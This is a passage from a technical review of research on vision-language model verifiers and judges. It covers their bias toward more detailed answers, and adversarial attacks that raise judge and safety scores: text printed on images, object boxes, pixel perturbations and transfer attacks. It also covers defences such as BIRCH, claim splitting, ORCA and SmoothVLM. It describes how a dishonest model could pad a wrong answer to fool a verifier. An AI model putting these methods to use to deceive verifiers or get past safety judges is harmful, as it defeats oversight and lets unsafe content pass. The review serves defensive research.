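| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 |

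Accuracy fell by 40.6 to 59.0 points for GPT-4o, Llama, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemini, and by less for Phi-4, when the more informative answer was the wrong one. All five models did worse than chance on those pairs of answers.

In one of several similar examples from Zou and colleagues, the question asked for the name of a park. Answer A gave no name, and answer B gave one and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The verifier chose B. When the researchers asked the same VLM the question directly, it replied that nothing in the image showed the name.

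The problem is hard to see in the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark because people preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of its pairs. A rule that always chose that answer would have scored about 68% without an image, and none of the eight VLMs that Zou and colleagues evaluated as ordinary judges scored higher. When the researchers sampled the pairs so that people preferred the more informative answer in half of them, accuracy fell to around 55%.

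The gap probably overstates the bias somewhat. Pairs in which the correct answer is also the more informative one are easier even for a verifier that weighs both qualities sensibly, and people may prefer a shorter answer for reasons other than correctness. But neither point explains why GPT-4o chose the answer people had rejected in almost three quarters of the $D_C$ pairs.

Length explains only part of the effect. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer without adding information, and kept only the pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini's from 40.6 to 33.7. Removing the image increased the bias by up to 18.6 points, so the VLMs must have been using the image to reject some false details.

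The answers in these benchmarks came from VLMs that were not trying to exploit the bias. A dishonest VLM could exploit it without altering the image. In the van example, B could describe the bakery, the colour of the clock face and the shape of its hands before giving the wrong time.

### Correcting the candidates first

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH, which needs no extra training. The verifier works as follows:

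1. It compares each candidate with the image, corrects what conflicts with it, and removes unsupported claims with an explanation. In one example it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image doesn't confirm the model.
2. It merges the corrected candidates into one text, the anchor.
3. It compares the original candidates with the anchor and chooses one.

The anchor has to cover the details that the candidates mention. Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler version, in which the verifier answers the question itself and uses that answer as a reference. This made GPT-4o better at rejecting false details, but it also rejected true ones that its own answer had left out. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy (in per cent) on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

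| Method | All pairs | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

Adding a caption of the image instead gave an overall score of 65.8%. Captions often leave out the disputed detail, such as whether the park's name is visible.

Across eight VLMs and both benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The gains were larger for VLMs with stronger vision, which write better anchors. BIRCH corrects and merges in one extra call to the model. In a test with LLaVA-OneVision, it took about twice as long per pair (7.5 seconds instead of 3.9).

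Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right on only 45.3% of the pairs in which the less informative answer was better. Sometimes a candidate's error remained in the anchor. In one case, a candidate gave 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the verifier failed to correct it. In another case, the anchor was accurate but the verifier still chose the more informative answer.

Zou and colleagues tested BIRCH only on unaltered images. If an adversarial image makes the verifier misread the clock, it will write the wrong time into the anchor and may change the one candidate with the right time.

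### When the candidates are images

VLM judges use images when they have no other evidence. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses comparison figures from computer-vision papers, which show several methods' outputs for the same input. A judge sees two to four of these outputs, labelled with letters, and picks the best on a named criterion such as sharpness or completeness. The correct answer is the output that the paper's authors claimed was best. The benchmark has 309 questions from 109 papers, and random guessing scores 32.2%.

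The best of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 68.6%. Vu and colleagues then ran six judges through control tests with changed inputs. One test replaced the outputs with blank tiles. Another replaced the named criterion with "Which output is better overall?" A third showed the outputs in every rotation of their order and counted how often the judge always chose the same one. The results (in per cent) include a fresh standard run for comparison:

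| Judge | Standard | No criterion | Blank tiles | Same choice in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6 | 39.5 | 29.8 | 20.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 53.7 | 52.1 | 30.1 | 41.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 51.8 | 26.9 | 51.5 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 27.8 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 63.8 | 31.1 | 64.7 |

Blank tiles brought every judge in VisionQ close to chance, whereas removing the image in Zou and colleagues' experiment lowered performance very little. These results are compatible because blanking the images in VisionQ removes the candidates themselves, while the candidates in the written pairs remain and the verifier can still choose between them by their style and detail.

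The judges kept 86 to 97% of their accuracy without the named criterion, but this includes the accuracy available from guessing. Counting only accuracy above chance, they kept between 54% (Gemma-4-E4B) and 93% (Gemma-4-26B-A4B). They still depend only weakly on the criterion, but the test can't fully distinguish following the criterion from judging overall quality well, because the winning output always comes from the source paper's own method or a variant of it and may well look best overall too. Vu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which two criteria favour different outputs in the same comparison.

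The authors' claims are also an imperfect answer key. Two people answered 126 of the questions without knowing the claims, and their definite answers matched the claims 58% and 68% of the time. On the 47 questions where both people matched the claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them 81% of the time.

Instructing a verifier of VQA answers to judge only whether the image supports an answer may have less effect than expected.

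### Planted errors

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four newer VLMs on errors whose locations the researchers knew. Their benchmark, FOCUS, has more than 4,000 altered outputs, which are either generated images or answers about images. For the answers, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a good answer to each of 600 questions with images, then introduce a specific kind of error, such as changing a red car to a blue one, moving a book from under a table to the top of it, or adding a statue to a park. Human reviewers checked the altered answers and set aside harmless changes, such as paraphrases, for a separate test.

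The evaluators were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, each with its highest reasoning setting. The table gives the range over the four evaluators for answers about images:

| Method of judging | Planted errors missed (%) |
|---|---|
| Score one answer | 32.3–44.1 |
| Score one answer on several named aspects | 24.6–33.3 |
| Compare the good and the altered answer | 13.1–22.8 |
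| Compare them on several named aspects | 11.6–15.7 |
| Score the altered answer with the good one as a reference | 15.1–21.8 |

In single-answer scoring, an evaluator missed an error if its score stayed the same when the answer was altered. In a comparison, it missed the error if it did not pick the good answer as the sole winner. With a reference, it missed the error if it gave the altered answer full marks. The tests differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But a verifier that scores candidates one at a time evidently overlooks many small visual errors, and "twenty to ten" in place of "twenty past ten" is that kind of error.

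Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison, and the figures in the table support them. Their test with harmless changes makes its advantage less convincing. In pairwise comparison, harmless changes left the evaluators' verdicts unaffected only 12 to 23% of the time, almost the same range as for real errors. The evaluators may have reacted partly to any difference between the answers, or to the smoother wording of the original. When evaluators scored answers individually without extra guidance, harmless changes left the verdict unaffected more often, about 43 to 50% of the time.

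Sometimes an evaluator mentioned the error in its explanation but gave the same score anyway. This happened more often in single-answer scoring, but counting those mentions as detections improved the results only slightly. Extra reasoning reduced missed errors when the evaluator scored single answers about images, but generally increased them in pairwise comparisons.

### Simple changes that raise a judge's score

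All these experiments used unaltered images. Two other benchmarks, FRAME and RobustMLLMJudge, test VLM judges on altered images, but the judges grade generated images, not VLM answers. The judge scores each image against the text it should match or against a safety policy, and the attacker alters the image to raise that score.

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built FRAME from 500 instruction-image pairs, divided equally among people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. To get images of varied quality, they often changed details of the instruction before generating the image, for example asking for four flamingos instead of three. People then scored how well each image matched the original instruction.

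The researchers applied eight visible manipulations that need no access to the judge. In five of them, they raised the brightness, adjusted the mid-tones, added black borders, drew boxes around objects, or applied a beauty filter to people. In the other three, they wrote the phrase "Reference Image", a keyword from the instruction, or the whole instruction on the image. None of these made the image a better match.

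Writing the whole instruction on the image had the most consistent effect, raising the average score for every judge in every domain. With GPT-4.1, the increases were between 4.0% and 7.0%. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the average for indoor scenes rose from 1.11 to 2.30. GPT-4o was especially sensitive to boxes around objects, which raised its indoor average from 1.14 to 2.05. Many of the largest percentage increases started from very low scores. For example, GPT-4o's 77.9% increase for animals was a rise from 0.67 to 1.19.

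Hwang and colleagues also counted the combinations of domain and manipulation in which a judge's average rose. It rose in 22 of 34 combinations (64.7%) for GPT-4o-mini and 23 of 34 (67.7%) for GPT-4o. These counts are weak evidence of vulnerability, because random fluctuations would raise the average about half the time, and they don't help determine which judge is more robust. The size and consistency of particular effects are better evidence.

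A verifier can also be misled when it compares images in pairs. Hwang and colleagues generated a second set of images from the same prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the two sets, showing it each pair in both orders. In four of the five domains, the original set won no more often than the new one. After they manipulated the original set, it won more often in all four.

They also tried two changes to the judge's prompt. One told it to disregard superficial changes, and the other asked it to reason step by step. These are GPT-4.1-mini's average scores over the four domains other than outdoor scenes:

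| Prompt | Original image | Black borders | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Warning about superficial changes | 1.27 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.79 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of black borders only slightly in absolute terms, from 0.14 points with the standard prompt to 0.13. The percentage effect fell more, from 10.4% to 7.4%, mostly because step-by-step reasoning raised the score of the unaltered images. Step-by-step reasoning also made the judge more sensitive to boxes, perhaps because the boxes drew its reasoning towards the objects inside them.

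### Three ways to obtain a score

Wang and colleagues tested much less visible changes with RobustMLLMJudge. The attacker knows the judging protocol but can change only the image. The attacker may have access to the judge's parameters, only to a related public model, or to neither.

How the judge's output becomes a score turns out to matter a lot. Let $v$ be the image and $F$ the VLM. In token-probability scoring, the VLM receives one question $q$, such as "Does this figure show a red car beside a tree?", and the score is the probability of a designated reply, usually "Yes":

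$$s = P_F(\text{Yes} \mid v, q).$$

In fine-grained decomposition, the judge splits the text or policy into smaller questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$, obtains a score $s_i$ for each, and combines them:

$$s = \mathrm{Agg}(s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

In the free-form protocol, the VLM receives a grading prompt $p$ and writes a reply, from which a program extracts the rating:

$$s \leftarrow F(v, p).$$

The quality test used 750 generated images and the texts they were supposed to match, with every score on a scale of 0 to 100. The strongest attack had full access to the VLM and a perturbation budget of 8/255. It aimed to make the VLM find evidence in the image for whatever the text described, whichever protocol the judge used. The last two columns give the share of the distance to 100 that the attack closed, which is calculated from the scores:

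| Protocol | Type | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Distance closed, LLaVA | Distance closed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | Token probability | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 | 96% | 55% |
| DSG | Decomposition | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 | 85% | 81% |
| TIFA | Decomposition | 84.8 → 94.0 | 87.8 → 96.6 | 60% | 72% |
| VIEScore | Free-form rating | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 | 7% | 62% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | Free-form rating | 84.3 → 88.3 | 83.4 → 94.6 | 26% | 67% |
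| Hwang and colleagues' prompt | Free-form rating | 84.8 → 88.3 | 81.0 → 94.0 | 23% | 68% |

Random noise changed each of these scores by at most 0.9 points, so the large increases come from how the perturbation was designed rather than just from disturbing the image.

### Robust, or just at the ceiling?

On LLaVA, the token-probability score rose by 35.6 points and the VIEScore rating by only 0.7. The raw increases aren't a fair test of whether written ratings are harder to attack, because the VIEScore rating started at 89.2 and could rise by at most 10.8 points.

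The last two columns of the table correct for this. On Qwen, the difference between protocols then mostly disappears, since the attack closed 62 to 68% of the distance for written ratings and 55% for the token probability. On LLaVA, the ceiling explains little of the difference, since the attack closed only 7% of the distance for VIEScore.

LLaVA's rating may respond to very little. Its average VIEScore stayed between 88.9 and 89.9 under all ten manipulations that Wang and colleagues tried, including blur, which lowered Qwen's rating from 82.0 to 74.8. A judge that gives nearly every image about 89 is hard to manipulate into a higher rating, but it is useless for telling good images from bad ones, so LLaVA's apparent robustness shouldn't count in favour of written ratings.

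The safety test leaves more room for scores to rise. Wang and colleagues took 750 unsafe images, for which a low score is correct, and the attacker tried to make them look safe:

| Safety protocol | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Several yes/no judgements, combined | 40.1 → 64.8 | 32.1 → 60.2 |
| One question about harmful content | 62.3 → 83.4 | 46.5 → 86.2 |
| Policy split into conditions | 59.6 → 60.6 | 81.8 → 98.7 |
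| Short prompt, free-form rating | 78.1 → 80.3 | 27.9 → 83.3 |
| Detailed policy, free-form rating | 71.3 → 77.2 | 11.2 → 54.9 |

Qwen's written rating rose by 55 points with the short prompt, so writing a rating did not protect it. LLaVA's rose by only 2 points, but LLaVA already rated the unsafe images 78 out of 100 before the attack.

In the question about harmful content, "Yes" means that the image is harmful, so an attack that only made the VLM answer "Yes" to everything would have lowered the safety score. The score rose, which suggests that the attack changed what the VLM detected in the image.

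### Attacking a judge through another model

An attacker without access to the judge's parameters can prepare the image on a related model. Images prepared on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the 32-billion-parameter version's VQAScore from 79.2 to 90.6 and its VIEScore rating from 87.8 to 92.4. VLMs trained specifically for safety judging were also misled. On the unsafe images, the score from PerspectiveVision, a safety judge built on LLaVA, rose from 26.5 to 60.7, and the score from LLaVA-Reward, trained from Qwen2.5-VL, rose from 34.8 to 61.7.

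Wang and colleagues also report successful transfer to GPT-5, but their results hardly support this. GPT-5's three written ratings rose by 0.2, 0.7 and less than 0.1 points, while random noise alone moved Qwen's ratings by up to 0.8. A commercial judge unrelated to the attacker's model therefore withstood this attack, although other attacks have transferred to other commercial VLMs.

Cropping or denoising the image before judging it helped against an attacker who didn't expect it. For Qwen's VQAScore, the attack raised the average score from 75.4 to 89.0. Random cropping reduced the attacked score to 79.9, and denoising with an image-generating model reduced it to 79.3. But when the attacker planned for cropping, the score after cropping was 87.8. Wang and colleagues didn't report a test in which the attacker planned for denoising.

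### When the verifier reads the same altered image

Grading an image against a text is close to checking a VLM's claim. A verifier that answers "Does this image show a clock at twenty to ten?" does almost what VQAScore does, with the candidate's rationale in place of the text. The experiments with RobustMLLMJudge show that a small perturbation can change the reply when the attacker has full access to the verifier or a closely related model. FRAME suggests that writing on the image can also sway a judge, so a printed notice saying "Loading permitted" might mislead a verifier without any hidden perturbation. Neither benchmark tested a VQA question.

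The attacker's task differs in two ways. To change a choice between candidates, the attacker must raise the wrong candidate's score above the right one's; raising both equally does not change the choice. The attacker must also anticipate what the candidates will claim, which is easy when the question is yes/no or the attacker controls one of the VLMs, and harder when honest VLMs write their own rationales.

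The image also has to mislead a VLM first, or there may be no wrong candidate to accept. The probability that a wrong answer gets through is

$$P(\text{VLM misled}) \times P(\text{verifier misled} \mid \text{VLM misled}).$$

Suppose an altered image misleads the VLM and the verifier on 40% of questions each. If they fail independently, the wrong answer gets through on 16% of questions. If they always fail together, it gets through on 40%, and the verifier catches none of the VLM's errors. Neither benchmark measures how often the two models fail together, because the judge is the only model in the test.

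A simple calculation shows when a text-only verifier, which the altered image can't mislead directly, is the better choice. Suppose two VLMs disagree, and an image-reading verifier picks the right answer in a share $u$ of disputes unless the image misleads it, in which case it is always wrong. If the image misleads it in a share $m$ of disputes, its accuracy is $(1-m)u$. It beats a text-only verifier with accuracy $t$ as long as

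$$m < 1 - \frac{t}{u}.$$

If $t = 0.60$, roughly what Adhikari and Lapata's text-only verifier achieved after a debate, and we assume $u = 0.85$, the image-reading verifier is better until the attack misleads it in 29% of disputes. With $u = 0.65$, which is closer to GPT-4o's result on Zou and colleagues' written pairs, that limit is only 8%. A verifier that makes poor use of the image therefore has only a small advantage, which an attack can erase by misleading it in a small share of disputes.

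The choice of model also affects $m$. As with the members of a vote, a verifier is less likely to share a misreading if its vision encoder differs from those of the VLMs it checks. But a different encoder does not reduce the preference for informative answers, which an attacker can exploit through the text alone.

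## Can rationales be checked claim by claim against the image?

The evaluators in Khan and colleagues' tests missed 32 to 44% of planted errors when they scored whole answers one at a time. A verifier might do better by splitting the rationale into statements, asking a vision model about each one, and combining the replies. Some protocols for grading generated images also use small questions, but they take them from the text that the image should match, not from a VLM's account of the image.

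### Four statements, one of them false

The first step is to decide what counts as a statement. *IntroConformal* (2026) gives a prompt for splitting a response about an image into statements. Each statement must express one fact, name its subject instead of using "it", and add nothing to the original. The prompt leaves out claims that an image cannot settle, such as "the scene is dynamic", and removes hedges, so "the clock appears to show twenty to ten" becomes "the clock shows twenty to ten". A VLM therefore can't protect a false claim by adding "possibly", but it also gets no credit for expressing honest doubt about a claim that turns out to be false.

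Suppose candidate B in the van example writes: "The white van stands beside a sign that permits loading until ten, and the clock over the bakery shows twenty to ten." This splits into four statements:

| Statement | True? |
|---|---|
| The van is white. | Yes |
| The van stands beside a sign. | Yes |
| The sign permits loading until ten. | Yes |
| The clock over the bakery shows twenty to ten. | No |

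Let $v_k$ be 1 if the verifier confirms statement $k$ and 0 otherwise. With $K$ statements, the system can average the results or require every statement to hold:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k, \qquad S_{\text{all}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k.$$

An accurate verifier gives B an average score of 0.75, so a system that accepts any rationale scoring above 0.7 accepts B. Under the strict rule, B scores 0 and is rejected.

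Averaging is easy to exploit. If B adds six true statements about the bakery, its average rises to 0.9, although it still has the time wrong. The strict rule prevents this but suffers more from the verifier's own mistakes. Suppose the verifier judges each statement correctly 95% of the time, independently, and candidate C makes the same four statements with the right time:

| Rule | Accepts C, all true | Accepts B, one false |
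|---|---|---|
| At least three of four confirmed | 98.6% | 86.4% |
| All four confirmed | 81.5% | 4.3% |

With ten true statements instead of four, the strict rule would accept the rationale only 59.9% of the time. It would also reject C for calling the van grey, although the van's colour has no bearing on the answer. Neither rule gives more weight to the statement about the clock, which determines the answer.

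### Statements lose their context

Splitting can also change what a statement means. If a second clock inside the bakery shows twenty to ten, "a clock shows twenty to ten" is true of the photograph, but B's original claim about the clock over the bakery is still false.

Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, tested splitting claims into separate facts, using 17,901 claims about photographs. For each claim, a VLM had to decide whether the image supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. When the VLM judged the facts separately, the whole claim counted as supported only if it judged every fact supported, and as contradicted if it judged any fact contradicted. This was less accurate than having the VLM judge the claim whole.

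Splitting claims into facts did not lower accuracy when the VLM read all the facts together as parts of one claim. The best accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 75.4% for unsplit claims, and it reached 76.5% when the VLM did the splitting itself. These gains are small, partly because 63.6% of the claims contained only one fact.

The split and unsplit versions made different mistakes, which was more useful. Their accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but they labelled 2,367 claims differently. Vethiappan and colleagues collected twelve predictions per claim from two VLMs and trained a small classifier on labelled examples to predict the right label. The classifier used the predicted labels, the VLMs' scores and the pattern of agreement, but not the image or the text. It scored 80.3%, compared with 75.6% for a majority vote over one VLM's predictions.

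At least one of the twelve predictions was right for 94.1% of the claims, but Vethiappan and colleagues point out that twelve random guesses among three labels would include the right one 99.2% of the time. High coverage is therefore of little use unless something in the candidates helps the system select the right one. The paper's tests included no attacks, and an attacker who can shift a VLM's confidence scores might mislead a classifier that relies on them.

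### The visual fidelity score

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, use the averaging rule to score rationales. Their visual fidelity score works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the question, the VLM's answer and its rationale, and writes yes/no questions about the visible details in the rationale. "Yes" always means that the detail is correct.
2. A verifier, also GPT-4o by default, receives the image and answers each question with one word.
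3. The score is the share of questions that the verifier answers with "yes".

The prompt for the first step rules out questions about people's motives, about details that the rationale doesn't mention, and about whether the answer itself is right. It also rules out asking about the same detail more than once. If a rationale says that someone wears a helmet because they are cycling on a busy street, GPT-4o may ask whether the street is busy but not whether the cyclist fears a head injury.

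In one example, a VLM answered that a photograph showed noon, when the right answer was afternoon. Its rationale mentioned a clock on a building without giving the time, and claimed that the shadows showed the sun at its peak. The rationale received a visual fidelity score of 0.50.

He and colleagues add a second score, contrastiveness, to detect rationales that leave out the decisive detail. A program first masks the answers in the rationale, and a text-only model then estimates how strongly the rationale implies each possible answer. Contrastiveness is the estimate for the VLM's own answer divided by the sum of the estimates for all the answers. In the noon example, the estimates were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and close to zero for the rest, which gives a contrastiveness of 0.57. The rationale fitted two answers because it omitted the time shown on the clock. Contrastiveness would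 not reveal the error in candidate B, because its false time clearly supports "yes" over "no".

### Does a faithful rationale mean a right answer?

He and colleagues tested whether visual fidelity indicates a right answer by subtracting its average for wrong answers from its average for right ones. They used 500 questions from each of three datasets, including VizWiz, which contains questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs, and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU.

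| VLM | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o | 0.085 | 0.024 | 0.090 |

Right answers had higher visual fidelity scores than wrong ones in every case, but the differences for the two stronger VLMs were small, and two of these differences (GPT-4o on VizWiz and Qwen on MMMU-Pro) were not statistically significant. The average difference was 0.106. An older text-only score of how well the rationale supports the answer had an average difference of 0.100, so by this measure checking the image alone added little. Multiplying visual fidelity by contrastiveness raised the average difference to 0.161.

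The link is weak partly because a VLM can describe an image accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, and partly because valid answers can be marked wrong when they differ from the answer key. An expert inspected 20 of GPT-4o's VizWiz answers that were marked wrong but had visual fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 valid. In one, the answer key had "tall buildings" and GPT-4o had correctly answered "downtown Toronto".

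Three experts also checked 210 generated questions from 100 rationales. They judged 95.2% of the questions properly grounded in the rationale and the image, and 95.0% of the verifier's answers correct. These figures are encouraging, but with about two questions per rationale, one wrong reply can change the score by half. And if most of the details were true, a verifier could answer 95% of the questions correctly and still miss many of the false details. He et al. don't report accuracy on false details separately.

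Agreement on whole rationales was lower. Two experts and the automatic score each classified 100 rationales as faithful or unfaithful. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the experts and about 0.5 between each expert and the score.

The verifier doesn't have to be a large model. On A-OKVQA and VizWiz, the average difference in score between right and wrong answers was largest with the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the verifier (0.154), followed by GPT-4o (0.109) and Gemma-3n-E4B (0.061). On VizWiz, however, Gemma scored GPT-4o's wrong answers higher on average than its right ones.

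The scores also helped people who, like a text-only verifier, had a VLM's answer and rationale but not the image. On A-OKVQA, showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy in judging answers by 11.1 points and reduced their belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. A system could pass the same scores to a text-only verifier, although a language model may not use them as people did.

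These results all come from unaltered images and VLMs that weren't trying to deceive anyone, so none of them are attack results. If an altered image made the verifier read the clock as twenty to ten, the verifier would confirm all four of B's statements and reject C's statement about the time. Under the strict rule, that one misreading would make the system accept B and reject C.

### Hydra and ORCA: asking several vision models

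Using several vision models makes it less likely that one misreading decides the result. In *Hydra*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a language-model agent that questions a VLM and other vision models, criticises their replies and asks again when they conflict. They tested it with four VLMs and report that it was more accurate than the VLMs alone on both clean and attacked images. The same team developed the approach further in *ORCA* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

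Take the question "Is there a person in the image?" ORCA handles it in these steps:

1. The agent asks the VLM for a caption and an object detector for a list of objects.
2. It decides from each reply whether a person is present. If the replies agree, it gives that answer and stops.
3. If they disagree, it asks the VLM to describe the person. Suppose the VLM mentions a brown shirt.
4. It asks all the vision models questions such as "What objects are wearing a brown shirt?"
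5. It compares the replies and either answers or starts another round, up to a maximum of three.

The question in the fourth step doesn't name the disputed object, so a model can't confirm the object merely by answering "yes". This is an advantage over the visual fidelity score, which a verifier that tends to say "yes" would inflate. The agent is an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads only text. Its tools, each with at most 3 billion parameters, are the detector DETR and two VLMs, PaliGemma and BLIP.

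Yu and colleagues tested ORCA with three VLMs and two attacks, with perturbation budgets of 16/255 and 8/255. They prepared the altered images on other public models and relied on transfer. The table gives accuracy (in per cent) under the first attack, Adversarial Illusions, averaged over three sets of 300 questions from POPE:

| VLM | Alone | With ORCA |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.4 | 85.0 |
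| MiniGPT-4 | 62.3 | 84.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 79.4 | 79.8 |

The average gain over both attacks and all three VLMs was 20.11 points, but much of it has little to do with resisting attacks. With mPLUG-Owl, ORCA mostly replaced a VLM that was already close to useless on this task. mPLUG-Owl averaged only 52.1% on unaltered images, and always answering "yes" would score 50% on POPE. Its scores on one set imply that it said "yes" to about 297 of the 300 questions.

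Qwen-VL-Chat, the strongest of the three, gained almost nothing from ORCA under this attack. On questions about absent objects that often occur alongside the ones in the picture, the attack lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 79.7% without ORCA and from 92.3% to 77.0% with it. On these questions, the attacked model was therefore less accurate with ORCA than without it.

The tools probably supply most of ORCA's accuracy. On a similar set of questions from MME, the three VLMs scored between 63.3% and 91.7% alone, and all three scored 93.3% with ORCA. The published results compare ORCA only with each VLM alone. Comparing it with a vote among the same tools would show how much the agent's questioning contributes.

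ORCA also reduced errors in captions. Under Adversarial Illusions, the share of MiniGPT-4's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 74% to 38% on a sample of 50 images. But Yu and colleagues did not report how many real objects the captions mentioned, so some of the improvement could come from captions that mention fewer objects.

On POPE, ORCA took about 33 times as long as a VLM alone, though Yu and colleagues had not optimised it for speed.

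The attacker in these tests didn't design the images around ORCA or its extra tools. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that transfer attacks are still a demanding test because they can mislead the tools as well as the VLM. An attacker who knew the design could try to make the first replies agree on a wrong answer, since the agent asks further questions only when they disagree. If an image misleads the VLM and the detector in the same way, ORCA accepts the wrong answer immediately. Yu and colleagues list confident agreement on a wrong answer as a problem for future work.

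### Is the VLM looking at what it describes?

A statement can be true even if the VLM didn't get it from the right part of the image. For example, the model may mention traffic lights because streets usually have them. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses "rationale" to mean the part of the image that a model relies on, whereas elsewhere in these pipelines the word means a written explanation.

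Their benchmark has 1,000 images, with marked regions for concepts such as colours, objects, actions and spatial relations. They gave 26 VLMs a prepared caption for each image and measured which parts of the image received the most attention at each concept's word. The best VLM's highest point of attention fell inside the marked region only 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. The best average precision, which compares the whole attention map with the region, was 31.2%, compared with 5.8% for random maps.

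These figures suggest that a VLM's true statements are weak evidence that it examined the relevant details. However, Chen, Li and Peng acknowledge that attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. The VLMs were also processing prepared captions rather than answering questions.

The benchmark's construction also gives some evidence about panels of image-reading verifiers. Several tools proposed regions for each concept, and three VLMs independently chose the best proposal or rejected them all. Chen, Li and Peng kept a region only if at least two VLMs chose it. Over 35,748 decisions, all three VLMs made the same choice only 18.3% of the time, and pairs agreed between 27.4% and 44.5% of the time. These rates imply that at least two agreed in about 67% of cases, so the remaining third had no majority.

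Choosing among several imperfect regions is harder than answering yes or no, so verifiers checking simple statements should agree more often. Despite the low agreement, 82.6% of people's ratings were positive in a check of 500 final results. But requiring all three verifiers to agree would have discarded most of the useful regions.

### Checking by program

When a statement concerns measurements, a program can check it exactly. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on computer-generated room layouts and posters. The task was to decide whether a layout met a written description, such as a bedroom with symmetric, identical nightstands.

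For each of 26 tasks, a person labelled about ten layouts as acceptable or not. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 checking programs from the description and these examples. Each program could look up the position, size and orientation of every object and test whether, for example, two objects overlapped or a chair faced a table. It then accepted the layout, rejected it or abstained.

Zhang and colleagues compared the programs with four language-model verifiers, which received either the layout's data or a picture of it. They combined the verdicts in four ways, including a majority vote and a weighting based partly on agreement. Most of the layouts were unacceptable, so they used the F1 score, which is high only if a verifier finds most of the acceptable layouts and seldom accepts bad ones. The table gives the range over the four rules:

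| Verifiers | Rooms | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.77–0.84 | 0.62–0.79 |
| Language models, layout data | 0.11–0.49 | 0.21–0.23 |
| Language models, picture | 0.12–0.35 | 0.35–0.59 |

The programs outperformed the language models under every rule. The models did badly even with the layout data, so exact positions weren't enough without exact calculation. The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because there were 50 of them against four language models, and GPT-5.4 had seen labelled examples before writing the programs.

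The programs also made some of the same errors. On one poster task, a majority vote scored 0.06, while the single program that did best on the labelled examples scored 0.95. Zhang and colleagues found that majority voting did poorly when many of the programs wrongly rejected good layouts.

This method suits layouts because the file already lists every object and its coordinates. A photograph contains only pixels, so a program checking the clock over the bakery would first have to call a vision model to find the clock and read its hands. An altered image could mislead that model.

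A program, like a text-only verifier, could check whether an answer follows from the times the vision model reports, but not whether those times are right.

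## Can a language model recover the right answer from an attacked image?

A photograph altered to make a VLM misread a clock may no longer cause the error if someone crops or blurs it, or rewords the question. Several defences rely on this. They query one VLM many times, changing the image or the question, and assume that the attack's effect will vary between responses while the true content stays the same. A vote or a language model then picks out what the responses have in common.

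More readings help only if their errors vary, as in a vote among different VLMs. Here all the readings come from one VLM and one photograph, so they probably share more errors than answers from different VLMs would.

### SmoothVLM: a vote over masked copies

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, designed SmoothVLM to resist adversarial patches, which are altered regions that an attacker places over part of an image. The system makes $N$ copies of the image, blacks out a random share of the pixels in each, and sends every copy to the VLM. A language model then checks each reply $R_j$ against the text that the attacker wanted. If $V(R_j)$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the majority verdict is

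$$A = \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} V(R_j) > \frac{1}{2}\right],$$

and the system returns a random reply from those that agree with $A$.

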